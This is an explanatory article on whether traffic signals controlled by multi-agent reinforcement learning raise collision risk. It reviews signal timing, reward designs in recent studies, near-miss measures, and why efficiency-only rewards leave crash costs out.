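# Collision risk in traffic signals controlled by multi-agent reinforcement learning

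## How learned traffic signals work and how intersection crashes happen

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. Researchers have used it to train both individual traffic signals and networks of them, usually with a score that rewards short queues and low delay. However, a signal that reduces delay by moving more cars through an intersection each hour may increase, reduce, or have no effect on the number of collisions there.

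Traffic engineers expect a signal to keep crashes unlikely and vehicles flowing. The University of Idaho teaches students of signal timing that a signal's main job is to do both by separating and ordering traffic. The two aims conflict in the details of timing.

### Movements, phases and intervals

The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), a US handbook for practitioners, defines a movement as something a road user does at an intersection, such as turning left from the south or walking over the western crosswalk. It defines a phase as a set of movements that get a green light together. Northbound and southbound through traffic commonly share a phase. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which sets the US national standard for signals, also counts the yellow and any red clearance that follow the green as part of the phase.

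Where people drive on the right, a driver turning left crosses the path of oncoming traffic. In a protected left turn, the driver has a green arrow and oncoming traffic waits. In a permitted left turn, the driver has to yield and find a gap. Many signals offer both in the same cycle. Permitted turns reduce delay because drivers can use gaps in oncoming traffic, but they also make the intersection more dangerous, a trade-off that predates learned signals. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for adding safety rules to learned signals, notes that many studies have found both effects.

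Engineers handle that conflict by rule of thumb. The National Academies advise them to choose the least restrictive left-turn mode that meets their goals for traffic flow and safety, and to tighten it if crashes accumulate. For a single left-turn movement, the threshold for considering protected-only operation is more than six left-turn crashes in one year, or more than fourteen in three years. Because these counts are so small, engineers may need years of records to tell whether a turn is dangerous or its crashes were due to chance.

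Two intervals put limits on how fast a signal can change. The minimum green is the shortest green a phase may have. Typical values run from 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast major road down to 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. The clearance interval is the yellow, plus any all-red time after it, that separates one phase from the next. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, the predecessor of the National Academies' handbook, contains a standard formula for its length in seconds:

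$$\text{clearance} = \underbrace{t + \frac{1.47\,v}{2(a + 32.2\,g)}}_{\text{yellow}} + \underbrace{\frac{W + L}{1.47\,v}}_{\text{red}}$$

Here *v* is the approach speed in miles per hour (the 1.47 converts it to feet per second), *t* the driver's reaction time, *a* the braking rate, *g* the slope of the road, *W* the width of the intersection and *L* the length of a vehicle. With the usual values of *t* = 1 second, *a* = 10 feet per second squared and *L* = 20 feet, a level 45 mph approach to a 70-foot intersection needs 4.3 seconds of yellow and 1.4 seconds of red. The National Academies later subtracted a second from the red, because drivers facing a new green need about that long to enter the intersection. Designers of learned controllers commonly fix the length of the clearance interval in advance, so the trained program controls only when it begins.

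The roadside cabinet holds a signal monitor, a device that checks the lamps for conflicting indications, such as green to both streets at once. If it finds a conflict, it overrides the controller and sets the junction flashing, typically red on every approach. A learned controller behind such a monitor could not keep showing conflicting greens. Any effect the controller has on crashes must come from choices that are individually legal: which compatible movements to serve, when to stop serving them, and what to serve next.

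### Fixed order and free choice

Fixed-time control follows a preset plan regardless of traffic. Adaptive signal control, in the broad sense, covers any system that changes its timing in response to measured traffic. A simple and very common version, which involves no learning, is actuated control. Detectors in or above the road call for a green and extend it while vehicles keep coming. The phase ends when a long enough gap appears between vehicles or when it reaches its maximum length. An actuated signal can also skip a phase that has received no call. FHWA lists improved safety and reduced delay as benefits of full actuation, so responding to traffic is not in itself a hazard.

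A learned controller is adaptive too, and Du and colleagues distinguish two ways it can control the phases. In cyclic control, the phases come in a fixed order and the controller lengthens or shortens each one. In acyclic control, the controller picks any phase at each step and holds it for a fixed time. Acyclic control is more flexible, so a busy approach can get green twice before a quiet one gets it once, but it removes the regular sequence that drivers at a familiar junction expect. Unless the designer adds a limit, no phase is guaranteed to come up within any particular time.

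### One decision by a learning signal

An acyclic signal might choose a phase every five seconds. Its **observation** is the data from its sensors, most often the queue on each lane and sometimes the position and speed of every nearby vehicle. For example, it might observe three cars waiting north-south and eight east-west. Its **action** is the phase to show next. The simulator then runs for five seconds and returns a **reward**, a number that scores the result. If the reward is minus the number of queued cars, and eleven are queued at the end of the five seconds, the reward is −11.

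Training on the immediate reward alone would produce a short-sighted controller. Switching the green costs several seconds of yellow and red in which hardly anyone moves, and the benefit arrives only afterwards. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

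The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and three rewards of −11, −8 and −5, the return is −11 − 7.2 − 4.05 = −22.25.

The Q-value of an action, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the return to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the controller's rule from then on. A controller with accurate Q-values has an easy job, since it shows the phase with the highest one. Training consists of improving the estimates. In their survey of the field, Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, set out the classic update, known as Q-learning:

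$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted best value available from the new situation *s′*, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the controller had estimated the value of switching to east-west at −30, received a reward of −11, and now rates its best next option at −18. The new target is −11 + 0.9 × (−18) = −27.2, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from −30 to −29.72. Training repeats this step many times in a simulator, such as the open-source program SUMO, which models each vehicle separately, until the estimates settle into a usable rule. A neural network usually replaces the table of estimates, because no table could hold every traffic situation. Other methods adjust the probability of each action directly instead of ranking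 actions by Q-value.

A collision affects these calculations only if it changes *R*. An efficiency reward is built only from measures such as queue length or waiting time, so a near miss that delays no one changes none of the numbers above.

### Many signals learning at once

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), each intersection is usually an agent, a decision-maker with its own observations and actions. It typically receives data from its own approaches and perhaps from its neighbours, rather than from the whole city. All the agents learn at the same time on the same streets, so the conditions each one faces change as the others learn. A green phase that worked well yesterday may work less well today because the next intersection now controls its signals differently. Donatus and colleagues call this non-stationarity and count it among the main obstacles to using MARL in transport.

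Learned traffic signal systems differ in where training and operation take place. At one extreme, a central program uses data from the whole network to control every signal, and at the other, each signal trains and runs alone on local data. A compromise is to train the signals with information from the whole network and then run each one on data from its own sensors. This suits real streets better because a junction can keep working when its link to the centre breaks.

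The reward can be local, such as the queues at one intersection, or shared, such as total delay across the network. A local reward clearly reflects the effect of an agent's own actions, but it doesn't penalize the agent for overloading the next intersection. A shared reward includes that penalty, but makes it hard to work out which agent's actions changed the reward. Designers often train one policy, or decision rule, and run a copy at every intersection. Pooling experience from all the intersections speeds up learning, but any bad behavior the policy learns will recur wherever the same conditions arise.

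A signal's timing also affects safety at the next junction, because it determines whether the platoons of cars it releases arrive there on green or just as the light turns yellow. FHWA notes that a fully actuated signal may stop a higher share of vehicles because it does not hold its green for platoons from upstream. Agents that observe only their own approaches could easily do the same, and each extra stop is another chance for a driver to brake when the driver behind does not expect it.

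### The crashes that timing can affect

FHWA's *About Intersection Safety* reports that crashes at US signalized intersections killed 4,204 people in 2022, the latest year in its table. That is about 35 percent of the 12,036 deaths at all intersections and 10 percent of all traffic deaths. Red-light running was involved in 1,272 of the deaths at signalized intersections, and 983 of the people killed there were pedestrians. Deaths at signalized intersections rose 26 percent from 2018 to 2022, while all US traffic deaths rose 15 percent.

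These counts don't show how many deaths different signal timing would have prevented. In FHWA's figures, a quarter of road deaths happen at intersections, but that share includes intersections without signals and deaths from all causes, such as speeding and drunk driving. The figures therefore don't support the claim by Du and colleagues that "problematic signal timing" causes roughly a quarter of US road accidents.

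FHWA's training slides, also titled *Signalized Intersections*, list the most common crash types at signals as right-angle, rear-end, left-turn, sideswipe, and pedestrian or bicycle crashes. Signal timing fairly directly affects all of these except sideswipe crashes.

Angle and rear-end crashes are both closely related to the moment a green ends. On the 45 mph approach described earlier, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 10 feet per second squared needs about 285 feet to stop. A car that keeps going covers about the same distance during a 4.3-second yellow, so every driver can either stop or reach the junction in time. If the yellow lasts only 3 seconds, the car covers just 198 feet. A driver between 198 and 285 feet away when the light turns yellow is then in the dilemma zone, too close to stop comfortably and too far away to reach the junction before the red.

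A correctly timed yellow removes the dilemma zone but leaves a wider band, from about 5.5 to 2.5 seconds of travel before the stop line, where some drivers brake and others keep going. The National Academies call this band the decision zone, though many engineers use "dilemma zone" for both. At 45 mph it runs from 365 to 165 feet before the stop line. A **rear-end crash** can happen if the leading driver stops and the one behind meant to keep going. The risk depends on when the signal ends the green, and how often. Actuated signals on fast roads use detectors set well back from the junction to hold the green until the decision zone is empty, but this protection is lost whenever the green reaches its maximum length or a coordination plan ends it. A learned controller that makes a decision every five seconds lacks this protection unless someone builds it in. A very short minimum green also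 risks rear-end crashes, because drivers who have just started moving do not expect to stop again.

An **angle crash** is a collision between vehicles from crossing streets, typically when one enters late and the other starts on a new green. The relevant decision is the length of the clearance interval, and a longer one is not always safer. Some studies found fewer right-angle crashes after engineers added a red clearance, but a long-term study for the Minnesota Department of Transportation found that the benefit lasted only about a year. Drivers may have got used to the extra second.

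In a **left-turn crash**, the turning car meets an oncoming one that is going straight. The main decision is whether to protect the turn, but the order of phases also matters because it can create a "yellow trap". This happens when a driver waiting in the junction for a gap sees the light turn yellow, assumes oncoming traffic has yellow as well, and turns into its path while it still has green. One remedy in FHWA's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) is to run both protected left turns before the shared green or both after it, so that the permitted turns end together. Another is a signal head that lets the permitted turn continue while oncoming traffic still has green. The first remedy depends on a fixed order. An acyclic controller could go straight from a shared north-south green to a phase for northbound traffic alone, which would create a yellow trap for southbound drivers turning left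 unless the designer has forbidden that step or fitted the right signal heads.

The signal decisions that affect **pedestrian crashes** are how long people get to cross and which vehicles may turn across their path during that time. An 80-foot crossing takes 23 seconds at 3.5 feet per second, a common planning speed, and FHWA's guidance adds about 7 seconds of walk signal for people to step off the kerb. Four queued cars clear in about 11 seconds by the National Academies' rule of thumb. A controller scored only on vehicles would tend to end the green at 11 seconds, so a rule it cannot override has to guarantee the other 19. Some agencies already reduce the green time pedestrians get by letting part of their crossing time run into the yellow, and FHWA warns that this can put people on the crosswalk just as permitted left-turners hurry to clear it.

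### Measuring how close a crash came

Crashes at any one junction are too rare for a quick comparison of two controllers, so researchers often count near misses, which traffic engineers call conflicts. How well conflicts predict crashes is a separate question. Researchers mainly use two measures to identify conflicts.

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and path. For one vehicle following another it is simple:

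$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap between the vehicles}}{\text{speed of follower} - \text{speed of leader}}$$

If a car traveling at 45 mph (66 feet per second) is 88 feet behind one that has slowed to 15 mph (22 feet per second), the closing speed is 44 feet per second and the time to collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. If both cars were traveling at 45 mph only 10 feet apart, the closing speed would be zero and TTC would be undefined, even though most people would consider that gap unsafe. *HERMES* (Islam and Das, 2026), which presents a system for predicting conflicts at signals, describes a related weakness: road users at intersections constantly brake, turn and yield, so TTC's assumption of constant speed and path often fails. TTC can then signal danger when a driver is already braking, or miss a danger that the current paths do not yet show.

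Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a point and another arriving at it. If a left-turning car clears the path of an oncoming car 1.2 seconds before that car gets there, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. It suits crossing paths, where TTC is harder to define, and can be calculated without predicting what drivers were going to do. However, it can't be calculated until the encounter is over, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for warning. Both measures depend on accurate tracking. Islam and Das cite a 2026 comparison in which post-encroachment times taken automatically from sensor data were generally more reliable than TTC, though neither was as reliable as the same measure computed from the true paths.

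## What published studies reward and measure

Most studies of learned traffic signals train the controller to reduce queues, waiting or delay, then evaluate it on similar measures. Studies seldom report time to collision or post-encroachment time. *Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of influential studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that few have thoroughly addressed how to avoid crashes or conflicts.

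### The usual efficiency rewards

The simplest reward counts stopped vehicles. If $q_l(t)$ is the number of vehicles queued on lane *l* at time *t*, the reward is

$$r_t = -\sum_{l \in \text{in}} q_l(t)$$

where the sum runs over the lanes leading into the intersection. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CROSS*, use this reward to train one controller for many kinds of road network. Their detectors cover the last 50 metres of each lane, so a car queued farther back costs the controller nothing.

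A second type of reward tracks waiting time. Let $W(t)$ be the total time that the vehicles now on the incoming lanes have spent stopped. The reward is the fall in that total since the last decision:

$$r_t = W(t-1) - W(t)$$

Delay is broader, because it includes slow driving as well as stopping. For each vehicle *v* it is the actual travel time $T_v$ minus the time the trip would take on an empty road with no red lights:

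$$r_t = -\sum_{v}\left(T_v - T_v^{\text{free}}\right)$$

Designers usually want to reduce network-wide delay, but separate agents have trouble optimizing it directly, as Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoordLight*, a method for coordinating neighbouring signals. Many researchers therefore reward local stand-ins, of which queue length has given robust results.

Pressure compares the two sides of an intersection. A common form of the reward penalizes the gap between the upstream and downstream queues:

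$$r_t = -\left|\sum_{l \in \text{in}} q_l(t) - \sum_{l \in \text{out}} q_l(t)\right|$$

The pressure reward is meant to spread queues evenly over the network and avoid sending cars onto a road that is already full. In *CoordLight*, Zhang, Goel and colleagues add the two queue totals instead of subtracting one from the other, so each agent is also penalised for the queues its neighbours face. Suppose ten cars are queued on the roads into a junction and ten on the roads out of it. The pressure reward is then zero, its best possible value, while the simple queue reward is −10 and the *CoordLight* reward is −20.

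Two efficiency rewards can also favour different phases. Say six cars are waiting north-south and have been there for 10 seconds each, while two cars have been waiting east-west for 90 seconds each. The controller must pick a phase for the next ten seconds, in which up to three cars can leave. (Ignore the yellow, and assume that no new cars arrive and that those left behind stay stopped.)

| Phase chosen | Cars left | Queue reward | Total waiting before | Total waiting after | Waiting-time reward |
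|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-south | 3 + 2 | −5 | 240 s | 260 s | −20 |
| East-west | 6 + 0 | −6 | 240 s | 120 s | +120 |

A reward based on queue length favors a green for north-south traffic, while one based on waiting time strongly favors east-west. So even without a crash term, the choice of reward affects how long drivers on a quiet street wait and how often the busy road gets a yellow.

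Many designers mix several measures. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller for a single intersection in Kuwait on

$$r_t = 0.3\,N_t - 0.3\,Q_t - 0.3\,\frac{W_t}{10}$$

where *N* is the number of vehicles that got through, *Q* the number queued and *W* their cumulative waiting time, the last two divided by the number of lanes.

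### Four recent network controllers

The table below compares four MARL papers from 2026. They are a convenience sample, chosen because each describes its reward, metrics, simulator and signal timing in detail. *CROSS* and *CoordLight* come largely from the same laboratory at the National University of Singapore, so the four papers are not fully independent. *HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for junctions where some sensors have failed, and *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) models three intersections in Melbourne. CityFlow is an open-source simulator built for reinforcement learning on large networks, and VISSIM is a commercial simulator.

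| Paper | Reward (all negative) | Main reported metrics | Simulator | Provision for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *CROSS* | Vehicles queued on incoming lanes | Queue length, speed, trip completion rate, trip time, delay, trip duration | SUMO | Non-conflicting phases; 3 s yellow |
| Zhang and colleagues, *CoordLight* | Vehicles queued on incoming and outgoing lanes | Average travel time | CityFlow | "Collision-free" phases; 2 s yellow; right turns always allowed |
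| Hu and colleagues, *HALight* | Vehicles waiting on incoming lanes | Travel time, queue length, waiting time, throughput | CityFlow | Preset phases; no yellow; right turns always allowed |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* | Delayed travellers, including pedestrians | Delayed travellers, vehicle delay, pedestrian waiting time | VISSIM | Fixed phase order; 3 s yellow, 2 s all-red, 10 s minimum green |

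None of the four studies lists collisions or near misses among its metrics, and the metrics they do list would miss many dangerous moments. Hu and colleagues, for example, count a vehicle as waiting only while it moves at less than 5 km/h, so a driver who brakes hard from 60 to 10 km/h and then carries on does not count as waiting.

Yellow times are most of what these papers include on safety. By FHWA's formula, with the usual reaction time and braking rate, a 2-second yellow is long enough only up to about 14 mph, and a 3-second yellow only up to about 27 mph. Greens in *CoordLight* can also be as short as 3 seconds, far below the usual minimum for through traffic on a fast road, because the controller chooses a phase every 5 seconds and a change of phase uses the first 2 seconds for the yellow.

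These are simulation settings, and a city would install its own clearance times. But the controller learned how often to switch under the simulated ones. *HALight* switches signals without a yellow phase, so each switch reduces traffic flow less in training than it would on a street. A controller trained this way might be expected to switch more often than one trained with realistic clearance times, though it would take an experiment to show whether it does.

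### What the literature reviews count

Zhang, Nassir and colleagues reviewed the rewards used in 44 peer-reviewed papers on multi-agent signal control. Twelve base the reward on queue length alone, and another five combine it with waiting time. Only two of the 44 consider travellers outside private vehicles, such as pedestrians. One paper, by Nie and colleagues in 2025, includes a "cumulative collision risk index" in its reward, along with waiting time and emissions. Another, by Hu and Li in 2024, penalizes phase changes, which would tend to limit the number of yellows whatever the penalty's purpose.

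Ten of the 44 papers date from 2025, and their rewards look much like the older ones.

| Reward in the 2025 papers | Number of papers | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length only | 4 | CityFlow (3), SUMO (1) |
| Queue length and throughput | 1 | Aimsun |
| Numbers of moving and waiting vehicles | 1 | CityFlow |
| Waiting time, throughput and variance of green time across phases | 1 | SUMO |
| Delay, queue length, waiting time, throughput, travel time and speed | 1 | SUMO |
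| Number of delayed travellers | 1 | VISSIM |
| Waiting time, emissions and collision risk index | 1 | SUMO |

The figure of one in 44 comes from a literature review inside a paper about something else. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues call their search extensive and name some of the journals and conferences it covered, but they give no search terms or rules for including a paper. Readers therefore can't check whether another search would have found more studies that reward safety.

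*The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to putting learned signals on real streets, cites an older count with similar results. That count comes from a systematic review of 26 years of research, in which 30 percent of studies based the reward on queue length, 13 percent on delay, 9 percent on waiting time, 6 percent on vehicle counts and 4 percent on throughput. The remaining 38 percent could include some safety rewards, so these figures don't show that safety is absent.

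The 2025 review that found few studies on crash avoidance was much more explicit about its method. It drew on peer-reviewed work indexed in Scopus and Web of Science, with more than 250 publications screened by abstract. It included studies with at least 30 citations, or 10 for those from 2023 and 2024, although elsewhere it gives the threshold as more than 20. It excluded preprints. This procedure favors influential work and is poor at finding recent work in a small niche, where one would expect safety studies to be. The review does list safety, along with emissions and equity, among the broader aims that have begun to appear in rewards.

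All of these percentages and totals concern rewards, so they don't show how often researchers measure safety after training. A controller trained on queue length can still be tested for near misses. A few researchers do measure safety. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, calls collision rate one of the most direct measures of traffic safety.

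### Why the same metrics keep coming back

Benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems for comparing methods, are part of the explanation. Donatus and colleagues complain that MARL research in transport suffers from inconsistent evaluation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take two of their simulated networks, each with 16 intersections, from a benchmark called RESCO, and they also use its signal settings of 10 seconds of green and 3 seconds of yellow. They follow what they call common practice in earlier work when choosing their six metrics, all of which concern traffic flow.

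*CoordLight* shows why studies keep reporting average travel time. Zhang, Goel and colleagues tested their controller on road maps and traffic data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York that earlier researchers had used. They ran most of the rival methods themselves, but copied published travel times for a few results they could not obtain, such as those for a controller called DenseLight. They could do this only because the earlier papers had also reported average travel time. To compare near misses, a researcher would probably have to rerun every rival method, and might need its original code.

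A common metric is useful. Both *CoordLight* and *CROSS* include max-pressure control, a rule that involves no learning and picks the phase that most reduces pressure. On the busiest Jinan data set, *CoordLight* had trained on the local traffic and averaged 199 seconds of travel time, against 274 for max-pressure. *CROSS* had trained only on artificial networks and did worse than max-pressure, averaging 314 seconds against 288. Only the comparisons within each paper are fair, because the two papers use different simulators and treat unfinished trips differently. These results show that the advantage of a learned controller depends heavily on where it trained. The metrics in these papers can't show whether the same holds for near misses.

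The actions a controller is allowed to take can also depend partly on the need for comparable results. Zhang, Goel and colleagues use acyclic control, in which each signal can choose any phase in any order. They say they did this for a fair comparison with earlier methods, and add that their method could work with other action sets that meet the safety and fairness requirements of real applications.

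### The case for leaving safety out

Researchers who leave crashes out of the reward are not simply forgetting about them. They have an argument, and it has three parts.

In these studies, the controller cannot show conflicting greens. Zhang, Goel and colleagues define a phase as a set of "collision-free" movements, and the controller can choose only among these phases. Clearance times are also fixed. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) states most directly that a fixed 5-second clearance interval enforces safety. The controller's task is to reduce delay. Alsaqabi describes average delay as the main burden on road users and the standard measure of a signalized intersection's performance.

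Alsaqabi's own controller is about as strong an example as the argument could have. It learns only how to divide the green time. It cannot change the order of phases or the 3-second yellow, and each green must last between 15 and 60 seconds. In simulation it cut average delay by 46 percent compared with fixed-time control and by 34 percent compared with a version of actuated control. Gains on a network tend to be smaller. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports delay reductions of 4.9 to 19.9 percent compared with actuated control on a simulated corridor in Coral Gables, Florida. A road agency with a congestion problem would want results like these.

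Chen, Fang and Sadeh argue, however, that agencies will not trust a learned controller without assurances that it complies with minimum green times and safety requirements. On this view, a controller must meet the safety rules before anyone considers its delay figures. This approach is sensible, provided that the rules cover the ways crashes happen.

Limits on signal phases guard against some types of crash. If crossing streets never have green together, two drivers who obey the signals should not meet in an angle crash. If every left turn has its own arrow, as in *CoordLight*, the same is true of a left-turn crash with an oncoming car. A fixed phase order like Alsaqabi's also stops the controller from choosing a sequence that creates a yellow trap.

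The argument is much weaker for angle crashes in which someone runs a red light. Alsaqabi acknowledges that the simulation assumes full compliance with the signal, leaving out red-light running and vehicles stopping over the line. The fixed clearance interval is meant to protect against late entries, but a simulation without late entries cannot show how well it works.

Even when the length of the yellow is fixed, the controller determines when and how often it appears, and both matter for rear-end crashes and red-light running. Under Alsaqabi's limits, a phase lasts 18 to 63 seconds including the yellow, so the signal could end between 57 and 200 greens an hour. In *CoordLight*, which makes a decision every 5 seconds, the maximum is 720. In a ten-cycle run under off-peak traffic, the Melbourne controller took about 93 seconds on average to complete its four phases, or roughly 155 phase endings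 an hour. These figures don't show that learned controllers switch more often than conventional ones, but any simulator could log the number of phase endings with almost no extra work.

Left-turn crashes are still a risk wherever a city allows permitted left turns, in which drivers yield to oncoming traffic and turn through a gap. A signal monitor does not treat these turns as a conflict. The phrase "non-conflicting phases" describes how the simulation was set up, and may not apply to every intersection where someone might install the trained controller.

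Pedestrian crashes are the largest omission, because "collision-free" usually refers to vehicles. *CoordLight* and *HALight* both allow right turns at all times, which on a real street would send drivers across crosswalks that people may be using. The Melbourne study does model pedestrians, and its controller cut their average off-peak wait from 317 seconds under a conventional fixed plan to 77. But its pedestrian green runs at the same time as the green for left-turning cars, which in Australia turn across the crosswalk beside them. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues correctly say that the left-turn and through movements in that phase do not conflict with each other, but the turning cars do conflict with people crossing the side street. For those pedestrians, the study measures only waiting time.

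## Why a controller trained to cut delay can ignore crashes

Even with fixed clearance times and compatible phases, a learned controller still has hundreds of legal choices to make an hour. If the reward measures only efficiency, the controller's crash risk is a side effect of training it to reduce delay. Whether this is a problem depends on how often the choice that reduces delay is also the safe one.

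### The incentive argument

Let $D(\pi)$ be the expected cost of delay under a policy $\pi$, and $C(\pi)$ the expected cost of crashes, both in dollars. A city would want the policy with the lowest total, $D(\pi) + C(\pi)$. An efficiency reward trains the controller to minimize only $D(\pi)$.

Compare two policies, A and B, where A causes more crashes. If their delays are equal, they earn the same score, and chance decides which one training produces. If A has less delay, training favors A however many crashes it causes. The city would still prefer B whenever

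$$C(A) - C(B) > D(B) - D(A)$$

that is, whenever the extra crashes cost more than the time saved.

This argument is a deduction, and it also applies to systems that don't learn. FHWA's *Balancing Safety and Capacity in an Adaptive Signal Control System* (2010) notes that the long-established adaptive systems SCOOT and SCATS adjust their timing to improve traffic flow without assessing the effect on safety. The researchers wrote that nobody knew whether maximizing efficiency in real time compromises safety. Learned controllers have more opportunities to cut delay by adding crash risk, though. SCOOT and SCATS make at most one decision per cycle at a junction, while the nine signals in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* act every simulated second.

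Training a controller to cut delay doesn't account for crashes, but this doesn't mean that learned signals cause more of them, because low-delay policies might happen to be safe. In simulation, Du and colleagues counted more collisions under learned controllers than under conventional ones, but we can't tell from these totals which signal decisions were responsible. Research on conventional signals helps because it has tested many of those decisions separately.

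### When the faster choice is riskier

Much of the evidence on individual timing changes comes from the same FHWA project. The researchers simulated a junction between a 45 mph main road and a 30 mph side street, then counted near misses ("conflicts") with software that scans the vehicles' paths. They also simulated a main road with three signals. Each figure below is an average over six one-hour runs, and none of the signals used a learning algorithm.

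| Change to the signals | Conflicts per hour before | Conflicts per hour after |
|---|---|---|
| Protected left turns become permitted only, traffic at capacity | 114 | 309 |
| Cycle shortened from 65 to 46 seconds | 132 | 175 |
| Cycle lengthened from 65 to 84.5 seconds | 132 | 98 |
| Yellow plus all-red shortened by 2 seconds | 132 | 138 |
| Three signals: one of the two opposing left arrows moved to after the through green | 430 | 504 |
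| Three signals: middle signal's timing shifted by +30 percent of the cycle | 430 | 477 |

The large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones because the project's counts don't always agree. For the lightest traffic, it reports both 185 and 116 conflicts an hour for what appears to be the same setting. Conflicts are also only a weak guide to crashes, as FHWA acknowledges.

The evidence is strongest for permitted left turns, which save time but depend on drivers' judgement of gaps, because crash records are consistent with the simulation. In the first row of the table, crossing conflicts, which resemble angle crashes, rose from 4 to 56 an hour. Each setting in that row had its own optimized cycle, so the row compares two complete plans that an engineer seeking efficiency might install.

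Thapa, Asaduzzaman and Abedi (2022), in *Evaluating Permitted/Protected Versus Protected Left-turn Signals in Louisiana*, compared 83 real intersections that had only protected left turns with 68 that also allowed permitted ones. Average delay was 50.7 seconds per vehicle at the protected-only intersections and 46.0 seconds at the others, but the difference was statistically significant only in the morning peak. After adjusting for traffic and road layout, they estimated a crash modification factor (CMF) of 0.334 for left-turn crashes, meaning about two-thirds fewer at the protected-only intersections. Those intersections also had 25.5 percent fewer injury and fatal crashes of all types, but the 9 percent difference in total crashes could have been due to chance.

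The two groups of intersections differed in speed, width and medians, and a statistical model may not fully adjust for those differences. Before-and-after comparisons avoid part of the problem. In *Safety Effects of Protected and Protected/Permissive Left-Turn Phases*, Medina, Shea and Azra (2019) studied Utah signals that changed to a flashing yellow arrow, which means drivers may turn after yielding. Left-turn crashes rose where turns had previously been protected only. They also rose by a third, or 0.28 crashes per approach per year, where permitted turns already existed under an older display. The flashing arrow lets engineers run the signal more flexibly, and a learned controller could use that flexibility to change the turn mode as traffic changes. If its reward contained only delay, the controller would be rewarded for saving the four or five seconds seen in Louisiana but not penalized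 for the extra left-turn crashes. This applies only where the designer lets the controller choose permitted turns.

Frequent switching exposes drivers to more yellow lights. For example, a fixed plan with four phases in a 120-second cycle changes phase 120 times an hour. A learned controller that makes a decision every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour. If half of them switch the phase, it changes phase 180 times an hour, or 50 percent more than the fixed plan.

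*Effect of signal timing on vehicles' near misses at intersections* (Islam, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) describes drivers who speed up and follow more closely during yellow and red, which raises the risk of a rear-end crash. In the FHWA simulations, conflicts fell steadily as the cycle grew longer, while the number per cycle stayed nearly constant at 2.2 to 2.5. The number of drivers who meet each yellow evidently matters too, because in other simulations from the project, with the cycle held at 65 seconds, conflicts per cycle rose from about 0.6 in light traffic to 3.1 at capacity.

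The 50 percent increase in signal changes in the example could therefore be misleading. If the fixed plan catches three cars in the decision zone at each change, 360 drivers an hour have to choose between braking and going. If the learned controller waits for gaps and catches one car each time, only 180 do, even though it switches more often. An efficiency reward gives the controller some incentive to wait for a gap, because a car that has to stop adds to the queue. But the reward is the same whether that driver brakes gently or hard, and a driver who speeds through at the last moment adds no delay.

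A controller may also lack the data to find the gaps. The detectors in *CROSS* reach back only 50 metres (164 feet), so on a 45 mph road almost every driver in the decision zone would be out of range.

Excess switching is a recognized fault of learned signals. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Noise Injection*, Velasquez Ortiz, Lárraga Ramírez and colleagues (2026) use the term "flickers" for premature phase changes triggered by small random variations in traffic. They added a penalty for flickers to the reward at one simulated intersection in Mexico. Phase changes appeared more stable, and queues were up to 40 percent shorter in heavy traffic, so some of the switching may also have increased delay. They mention safety as a reason to limit switching, but queues and flickers don't measure how many drivers came close to a crash.

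In heavy traffic, cutting delay and preventing crashes may both favor fewer signal changes. With 5 seconds of clearance per change, the 120 changes in the example take up 17 percent of the hour and the 180 changes take up 25 percent. At a busy junction that lost time adds a lot of delay, so a controller trained to cut delay should learn to hold its greens longer. At a quiet junction the lost time adds little delay, so switching quickly for each arriving car reduces delay overall. The optimized cycle in the FHWA project was 80 seconds at capacity and 38 seconds at 30 percent of capacity.

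The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) divides its advice on red-light running in much the same way. It suggests retiming the signal to reduce delay where traffic exceeds 70 percent of capacity, and lengthening the cycle by 10 seconds where traffic is below 60 percent, which will often add some delay. A controller trained to cut delay would tend to make the first change but not the second. By this reasoning, it would be riskiest when traffic is light, and studies that concentrate on peak traffic would miss this.

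**Skipped and reordered phases** may surprise drivers. A driver who knows a junction may start rolling forward when the cross street's left arrow ends, because their own green has always come next. The National Academies include drivers' expectations among the factors associated with red-light running. In the 26-year review that Chen and colleagues cite, 62 percent of studies let the controller choose the next phase and its duration, so unexpected sequences are possible in much of this research.

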